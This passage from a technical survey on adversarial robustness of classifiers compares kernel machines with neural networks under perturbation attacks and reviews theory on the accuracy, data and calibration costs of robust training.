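Unlike the feature-space objective, this one doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the damage. At the top of the Gaussian bump from the earlier example, the gradient is zero, so the approximation predicts no change in the score. The true drop is tiny for a budget of 0.1 but 0.39 for a budget of 1.

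The solution has more coefficients than an ordinary kernel machine because each training point contributes the kernel and its derivative with respect to every input feature. The training algorithm stores a perturbation vector for each point. One update moves this vector along the gradient of the score and clips its entries to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, and a second update adjusts the coefficients.

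With more than two classes, Yadav and colleagues restrict the form of the solution. For ten classes and 784 pixels, this reduces the coefficients per training image from 7,850 to 804, but it makes the problem non-convex. The algorithm therefore projects its solution back to the restricted form every epoch or two, solving each projection only approximately. Training took about 24 hours for ten classes and 15 minutes for two, compared with 30 seconds and 5 seconds for the same kind of classifier without adversarial training.

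### Kernel machines compared with neural networks

The table gives accuracy in percent on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, under projected gradient descent attacks with $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The adversarially trained classifier used a training budget of 16/255. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet is a large one, both without adversarial training.

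| Classifier | No attack | 8/255 | 20/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian logistic, adversarially trained | 88.4 | 86.3 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| Laplacian ridge | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 35.5 |
| Laplacian logistic | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 29.3 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| Gaussian SVM | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 13.7 |
| LeNet | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 17.6 |
| WideResNet | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 1.0 |

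The adversarially trained classifier has the lowest accuracy without an attack and by far the highest under strong attacks. It still classifies most images correctly at 20/255 and 32/255, well past the 14/255 at which a feature budget for the same kernel becomes useless. The true robust accuracy may be lower, because the attacks were found by a search that can miss perturbations that would fool the classifier.

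It is less clear how much of this is due to adversarial training, because the paper's tables report results before and after it on different data sets. Before adversarial training, Gaussian logistic classifiers had 87.0% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and 72.3% at a perturbation of 8/255. On the QMNIST digits, the figures were 97.5% and 95.7%. The only results in the tables after adversarial training are for KMNIST, where accuracy fell by 2 points at 8/255. Yadav and colleagues also compare the two versions directly in charts, and report that adversarial training made the classifiers more robust.

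Their text seems to contradict this by reporting 73.4% on KMNIST at 40/255 for the ordinary Gaussian logistic classifier, which would leave little for adversarial training to improve. That figure probably belongs to the adversarially trained classifier, whose results it closely fits. The same sentence gives 16.2% for the Gaussian SVM, but the table for that classifier gives 3.9%.

Their main claim is that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks even without adversarial training. This clearly holds on FashionMNIST, where, at a budget of 8/255, the Laplacian SVM classified 69.1% of images correctly, LeNet 26.9% and WideResNet almost none. On KMNIST, the networks were ahead at 8/255, and the kernel machines overtook them only under stronger attacks. The advantage therefore depends on the data and the size of the perturbation budget.

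Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation that fools each classifier on individual images. On KMNIST, the median size of this perturbation was nearly twice as large for the logistic kernel machine as for adversarially trained networks.

Earlier studies were less favorable to kernel SVMs. Yadav and colleagues report that Wang (2021) found SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, and that Han and Rubinstein (2017) made a Gaussian SVM much more robust by carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness. Yadav and colleagues disagree with Wang and find kernel machines robust with a Laplacian kernel or a well-tuned Gaussian one. They may disagree partly about what counts as robust. On FashionMNIST, the Gaussian SVM's accuracy was 50.7% at 8/255, far better than either network's, but only 8.3% at 20/255.

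The choice of kernel matters in both accounts. Yadav and colleagues found that less smooth kernels were usually more robust, and that a shorter length scale, which makes similarity fall off faster with distance, generally helped the Laplacian kernel under strong attacks. But a short length scale also makes the score nearly flat away from the training points, so a gradient-based attack can fail there for lack of a usable gradient, even when the decision boundary is close.

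To check for misleading gradients, they repeated the attacks with a method that estimates the gradient from changes in the loss. This second attack reduced accuracy less than projected gradient descent did on every full kernel machine they tested. That is only partly reassuring, because the method probes the loss with steps of at most 0.001, and its estimates are also close to zero where the loss is flat. The check did expose false robustness in a classifier built from random Laplacian features, which kept 83.6% accuracy on KMNIST under projected gradient descent at 12/255 but only 15.3% under the second attack.

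Results on tabular data are mixed. Yadav and colleagues attacked three data sets with CaFA, which keeps altered records valid. They compared a neural network with kernel ridge regression and a recursive feature machine, a kernel method that learns which input directions matter. The table gives accuracy in percent after the attack with a budget of 0.03.

| Data set | Neural network | Kernel ridge | Recursive feature machine |
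|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 38.1 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Bank Marketing | 80.8 | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| Adult | 61.3 | 45.4 | 33.7 |

They conclude that kernel machines are more robust on the first two data sets, but a different kernel method does best on each, and the other does worse than the network. The accuracies cover only the records that satisfied the validity rules, so they don't all describe the same sample. On Bank Marketing, kernel ridge regression did better after some attacks than before them.

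Learning features can also reduce robustness. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, feature learning raised a Gaussian kernel machine's accuracy on unperturbed images from 62.6% to 82.5%, but lowered its accuracy under a perturbation budget of 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were designed for neural networks and so may make kernel machines look more robust than they are. They think this is unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. They also offer no theoretical guarantee, and they test only on fairly simple data where kernel machines can compete with neural networks.

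## What robust training costs in accuracy and data, and what it guarantees

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs in many of the experiments above, with both AD-SVM and kernel machines. For linear classifiers on simple artificial data, formulas give the exact size of this drop and show which features cause it.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose each input has one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The strong feature has a mean of 2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class. Each weak feature has means of 0.3 and −0.3. Every feature also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Let $\mu$ be the vector of means in the positive class, and let the offset be zero. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that a classifier with weights $w$ then has

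$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu\cdot w}{\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu\cdot w-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 62% of the time, but the average of all 100 is correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the strong feature. Without an attack, the best weights are proportional to the means, so the classifier relies heavily on the weak features. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ in effect lowers each feature's mean by $\varepsilon$. The best weights are then proportional to $\mu_j-\varepsilon$, and zero for any feature whose mean is below $\varepsilon$.

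| Weights (strong, each weak) | Best for | Clean accuracy | Robust, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Robust, $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.3 | No attack | 99.98% | 96.6% | 20.3% |
| 1.8, 0.1 | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 99.93% | 98.0% | 63.3% |
| 1, 0 | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 97.7% | 96.4% | 93.3% |

At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the classifier that is best without an attack does much worse than guessing, because every weak feature points to the wrong class. Protecting against $\varepsilon=0.2$ barely reduces clean accuracy, since the weak features still carry some information after the attack. Protecting against $\varepsilon=0.5$ reduces clean accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, because it requires ignoring the weak features altogether.

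The example is adapted from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their strong feature is a biased coin that equals the label with probability $p$, for example 0.95, and is otherwise its opposite. The $d$ weak features are Gaussian with means $\pm\eta$. They prove a limit for every classifier, linear or not. If the clean error rate is at most $e$, the robust accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of at least $2\eta$ is at most

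$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The limit arises because the opponent can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. After the attack, a positive input whose coin is correct looks the same as an unaltered negative input whose coin is wrong, so no classifier can get both right. A classifier that is right about nearly all the unaltered inputs with a wrong coin must fail on nearly all the attacked inputs with a correct one, and inputs with a correct coin are 19 times as common as those with a wrong coin. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the distribution.

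For an SVM with weights of length 1 and unlimited data, Tsipras and colleagues show that the training objective determines whether the classifier is more accurate on clean data or more robust. If $\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$ and $p\le0.975$, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy against budgets of $2\eta$ or more. Minimizing the worst-case hinge loss instead gives a classifier that uses only the coin and has accuracy $p$, both on clean data and under attacks with budgets below 1.

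Linear classifiers trained on MNIST showed a similar pattern. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while robust training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, much as removing the weak features does in the table.

### Exact results for limited data

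With limited data, errors in estimating the weights affect both clean and robust accuracy. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculate this effect for the same kind of Gaussian data they used in their work on separability under attack. In their plots, the mean vector has length about 1, so no linear classifier can exceed 84% clean accuracy. Simulations with 400 features, averaged over 100 runs, closely matched the theory.

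The outcome depends on whether the training data is separable under attack. For $\ell_2$ budgets, the formula gives a limit for separability of about 3.7 training points per feature without an attack, and about 1.5 if the budget is half the length of the mean vector. With 400 features, these limits are roughly 1,480 and 600 points.

Below this limit, training against $\ell_2$ attacks doesn't affect clean accuracy or improve robust accuracy, because gradient descent approaches the direction of the ordinary SVM whatever the budget. Training against $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks changes the direction and lowers clean accuracy.

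Above the limit, training against $\ell_2$ attacks raised clean accuracy at every ratio of points to features. For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, clean accuracy rose and then fell as the budget grew, and the budget at which it began to fall depended on the amount of data. Some of the gain may come from the weight norm in the loss, which discourages overfitting. The training objective had no other penalty on $w$, so an ordinary SVM with a well-chosen penalty might have gained as much.

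These plots can't show which training budget is best against a given attack, because Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi always set the training and attack budgets equal. Raising the budget therefore makes both the training more cautious and the attack stronger. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, for some amounts of data, robust accuracy even rose with the budget over part of the range, presumably because the training improved the weights enough to more than offset the stronger attack.

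In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) vary the two budgets separately. In their model, a true weight vector determines the labels, possibly with noise. The features come in blocks with different variances, and the budget is an $\ell_2$ ball stretched by a different factor for each block. The paper splits the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of points that the classifier gets right but the opponent can push across the boundary.

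If all features are of the same type, any benefit from adversarial training disappears as the amount of data grows. The difference in robust error between training with any budget and training with none shrinks at least as fast as $d/n$. A budget that is the same in all directions penalizes only the length of $w$, and with plenty of data both kinds of training find nearly the same direction.

When two blocks of features are equally useful but not equally robust, the choice of budget matters however much data there is. Tanner and colleagues trained with budgets that protected the robust block, the fragile block or both equally. Protecting the fragile block more raised the clean error and lowered the boundary error, and their sum could rise or fall. Equal protection worked well because an attack of the same size does more harm to fragile features, so training already reduces their influence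 the most.

If the attacker can mainly change features that have no bearing on the true label, a large enough training budget eliminates the boundary error without raising the clean error. For example, a spam filter that has learned a chance correlation between spam and the length of the subject line can drop it without losing accuracy. If the attack acts along the true weights, however, the robust error is lowest at one particular training budget, which the learner has to find by cross-validation.

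Tanner and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary penalty on $\|w\|_2^2$ could replace the training budget. Even with the penalty strength that gave the lowest clean error, that error still depended on the training budget. For small budgets, adversarial training is approximately ordinary training with two added penalties, one proportional to a weighted length of $w$ and the other to the square of that length.

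### When training with the true budget backfires

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that training with the same perturbation budget the opponent will have can lower robust accuracy when there are fewer training points than features.

In their model, one feature determines the label exactly. Suppose it is $+6$ for positive points and $-6$ for negative ones, and the other features are noise. The opponent can change only the informative feature, by less than 6, so an attack never changes the true class. A classifier that used this feature alone would withstand every attack. But with more features than points, the noise features also separate the training data by chance, and the classifier with the largest margin uses the noise features too.

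Let $\gamma$ be the margin that the noise features alone can achieve on the training points. If the training budget is $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$, the weight of the informative feature and the combined length of the noise weights are in the ratio

$$(6-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}):\gamma$$

A larger training budget makes the informative feature look less useful, so training shifts weight to the noise. Against an attack with a budget of $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$, the robust error is

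$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(6-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})(6-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})}{\gamma}\right)$$

This robust error always rises with the training budget. With 50 points and 1,000 features, one of the settings that Clarysse and colleagues simulate, $\gamma$ is about 4.4. Under an attack of 4.5, ordinary training has a robust error of about 2%. Training with a budget of 3 raises it to 15%, and training with the true budget of 4.5 raises it to about 30%. Robust training does worse here even with the correct budget because the learner has too little data to tell the informative feature from the noise.

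The same theorem covers small $\ell_1$ budgets, where the opponent puts the whole change into a single feature, but not $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks. An $\ell_\infty$ attack also reduces the apparent value of the noise features, which works against the effect.

Image experiments with neural networks showed similar harm on small samples. Clarysse and colleagues let the opponent cover part of a photograph with a 2 × 2 black mask, blur a bird as if it were moving, or change the lighting on it. Training against motion blur increased the robust error with 20 images but reduced it with 50. Training against lighting changes was harmful with fewer than about 200 images. With 20 images, adversarial training made the networks change their predictions slightly less often under attack, but it raised their clean error by more. Stopping training early did not remove the problem.

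Tsipras and colleagues observed almost the opposite on MNIST, where training against $\ell_2$ attacks improved the clean accuracy of networks when they had little data and reduced it when they had more. Much of the difference comes from the type of attack. Small changes spread over all the pixels barely affect what a digit looks like, so learning to resist them helps a network that has few examples to learn from, whereas a mask or a blur removes information the classifier needs.

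A small training set alone therefore doesn't mean that robust training will do harm. AD-SVM's spam experiments had more training points than features, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. FDROP's larger test had far more features than training points, and FDROP still beat the ordinary SVM, though not under a deliberate attack.

### Perturbations that change the true class

Robust accuracy counts an error whenever the opponent can change the prediction, even if the alteration would also change the correct answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate these cases. They assume that the true class depends on a linear score $v\cdot x$ and call an attack consistent if it leaves this score unchanged, so that $v\cdot\delta=0$. For a classifier without an offset, a consistent attack with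 budget $\varepsilon$ can bring a point to the decision boundary exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\min_{\nu}\|w-\nu v\|_*\ \ge\ |w\cdot x|$$

The minimum is the distance from $w$ to the nearest multiple of the true weights. It replaces $\|w\|_*$ in the ordinary condition.

In the earlier example with $w=(3,-4)$ and $x=(1,-0.5)$, the score is 5 and an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack needs a budget of $5/7\approx0.71$. If the true weights are $v=(1,-1)$, the minimum is 1, so a consistent attack needs a budget of 5. That attack must raise both features by 5, which leaves their difference unchanged. Requiring consistency has the same effect here as dividing the opponent's budget by 7.

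This definition requires more than keeping the true label. The ordinary attack in the example lowers the true score from 1.5 to 0.07. The score is still positive, so the true label doesn't change, but the attack doesn't count as consistent. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure therefore underestimates a classifier's vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, while the usual robust error overestimates it.

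For Gaussian data, both errors fall as the training set grows, and the consistent error falls faster. More data brings $w$ closer to the direction of $v$, which leaves a consistent attack less to exploit. Some vulnerability remains at any fixed ratio of points to features, because even the best possible estimate of $v$ is slightly off.

In a second model, the learner sees noisy features derived from a separate set of underlying variables. Over the range that Vilucchio and colleagues plotted, adding features lowered the total error under consistent attacks, but the share of points classified correctly before such an attack and incorrectly after it stayed level or rose slightly. Both trends reverse when the number of features becomes extremely large.

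The ordinary measure is right for spam evasion, because editing a spam email doesn't change its true class. Consistent attacks matter more for images and physical measurements, where a large enough change can alter the true class.

### Robustness to changes in the data

A classifier that withstands adversarial perturbations may still fail when the test data are distributed differently from the training data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study this with two Gaussian features. The core feature always agrees with the label. The spurious feature agrees with it in most of the training data, for example 95%, but in only half of the test data. In photographs of birds, the background is a spurious feature, because waterbirds usually appear in front of water but can also stand on land.

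To stay manageable, the analysis avoids the min-max problem by using two-stage training. The first stage fits a linear classifier to the clean data. The second computes the worst perturbations against that classifier and fits a new one to the perturbed data. In simulations, recomputing the perturbations at every training step gave similar patterns.

If the spurious feature separates the classes more clearly than the core feature and the spurious correlation is strong, training with either $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduces accuracy on the balanced test data. An $\ell_\infty$ budget moves both features by the same amount, so the feature that separates the classes less clearly loses a larger share of its value. In this case that is the core feature, so training shifts weight to the spurious one. When the core feature separates the classes more clearly, training shifts weight to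 it instead, and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can raise accuracy on the balanced test data. They can also help when the spurious correlation is only moderate.

This corrects earlier work by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, which described a more general conflict between the two kinds of robustness. But Wang and colleagues calculated the effects for a budget of only 0.01, with feature means between 0.5 and 3, so their results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. They also tested only synthetic data, because it is hard to measure how separable a feature is in real data.

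### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

An input that the opponent can push to the wrong side has a robust margin of zero or less, so its worst-case hinge loss is at least 1. The average worst-case hinge loss is therefore an upper bound on the fraction of inputs misclassified under attack. If training brings the average down to 0.2, the classifier labels at least 80% of the training points correctly under every permitted perturbation.

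A held-out test set gives a simple guarantee for new data. The closed form determines exactly which test points survive the worst attack. If 900 of 1,000 survive, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the classifier's true robust accuracy is at least 86.1%. The guarantee holds only if the learner didn't use the test points to choose the weights or the budget, future inputs come from the same distribution before the attack, and the opponent stays within the budget. The calculation works for free-range and restrained budgets as well as for norms.

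These results do not show that the classifier with the lowest worst-case hinge loss also makes the fewest errors under attack, but it does in the Gaussian example with 100 weak features. For weights of a given length, the expected loss falls and robust accuracy rises as $\mu\cdot w-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ increases. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the best weights for each budget in the table.

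With a different distribution, minimizing the worst-case hinge loss may not maximize robust accuracy. In an example with one feature and $\varepsilon=0.3$, a third of the points lie at $-1$ and are all negative, a third lie at $+1$ and are all positive, and a third lie at 0, split evenly between the classes. Minimizing the worst-case hinge loss (with a small or no penalty on $w$) puts the boundary at 0, where the opponent can cause an error on every point in the middle group, so robust accuracy is 67%. If the boundary is at 0.5, the opponent cannot move the middle group across it. Half of that group is then always classified correctly, and robust accuracy rises to 83%. But the lowest average worst-case hinge loss with that boundary is 0.69, compared with 0.48 for the boundary at 0, so training produces the classifier with lower robust accuracy.

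Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) show in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that this is a general problem with convex losses. A training loss is calibrated to a measure of error if any classifier close to the lowest possible expected loss is also close to the lowest possible expected error. They prove that for linear classifiers, no convex function of the margin is calibrated to the error under attack.

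Their argument considers one input at a time. If the weights have a dual norm of 1, the opponent causes an error whenever the margin is at most $\varepsilon$. Now take an input for which both labels are equally likely. With a score of zero, the opponent can cause an error whichever label turns out to be correct. With a score beyond $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the classifier is wrong only half the time. The learner should therefore commit to one side. But for a convex loss $\phi$, the expected loss at a score $s$ is

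$$\tfrac12\phi(s)+\tfrac12\phi(-s)\ \ge\ \phi(0)$$

so a score of zero always has the lowest expected loss. The logistic loss actively favors it. The hinge loss is the same for all scores between −1 and 1, so it gives the learner no reason to move away from zero. Replacing the hinge loss with the logistic or squared hinge loss to speed up training doesn't solve the problem.

The 2021 paper *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* extends the result to a broad class of generalized linear models and to classifiers built from ReLU functions, which are common in neural networks. It notes that practical methods nevertheless rely on convex losses. The result concerns distributions in general, so it doesn't rule out good performance on a particular one. For example, if the data is separable under attack, an average worst-case hinge loss of zero means zero errors.

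Bao and colleagues recommend some nonconvex losses that are calibrated as alternatives, but these losses bring back the risk of local minima. Directly minimizing the number of training errors is also hard. For linear classifiers, it is NP-hard in general even without an adversary, which is the $\varepsilon=0$ case of the adversarial problem.

The computational difficulty of robust training depends on the kind of label noise. In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020), Montasser, Goel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for every $\ell_p$ budget when labels flip at random. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi allow arbitrary label errors in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020). They give an algorithm and a nearly matching hardness result, and prove that $\ell_\infty$ budgets are harder to handle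 than $\ell_p$ budgets with $p$ between 2 and infinity.

### Do the results apply to AD-SVM's budgets?

The theoretical results on accuracy, data and calibration in this section cover norm budgets, stretched $\ell_2$ balls and, in the main theorem of Clarysse and colleagues, changes to a single feature. They don't cover the free-range or restrained attack, but the closed forms for those attacks show what happens in the simple examples.

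Free-range training involves the same trade-off as training under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. In the example with 100 weak features, suppose each feature's range runs from its 1% to its 99% quantile and the opponent moves only the positive class. A free-range opponent can then match the two class means of a weak feature once $C_f$ reaches about 0.22, but it needs about 0.66 for the strong feature. Between these values, the best classifier ignores all the weak features, as it does under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5.

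Restrained training largely avoids it in this example. If the target is the centroid of the negative class and $C_\delta=0$, the attacker can move each feature by up to the same fraction $C_\xi$ of its distance to the target. Weak features start closer to the target, so they move less. They remain useful until $C_\xi$ reaches about 0.78, and the strong feature remains useful until almost 1. This may partly explain why restrained training reduced clean accuracy much less than free-range training did on web spam.

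The harm on small samples probably carries over to free-range training. In the data of Clarysse and colleagues, the informative feature ranges from −6 to 6. A free-range opponent who can change only this feature lowers it by $12C_f$ for every positive point. That narrows the gap between the classes as much as a budget of $6C_f$ applied to both. With more features than points, training would therefore shift weight towards the noise again.
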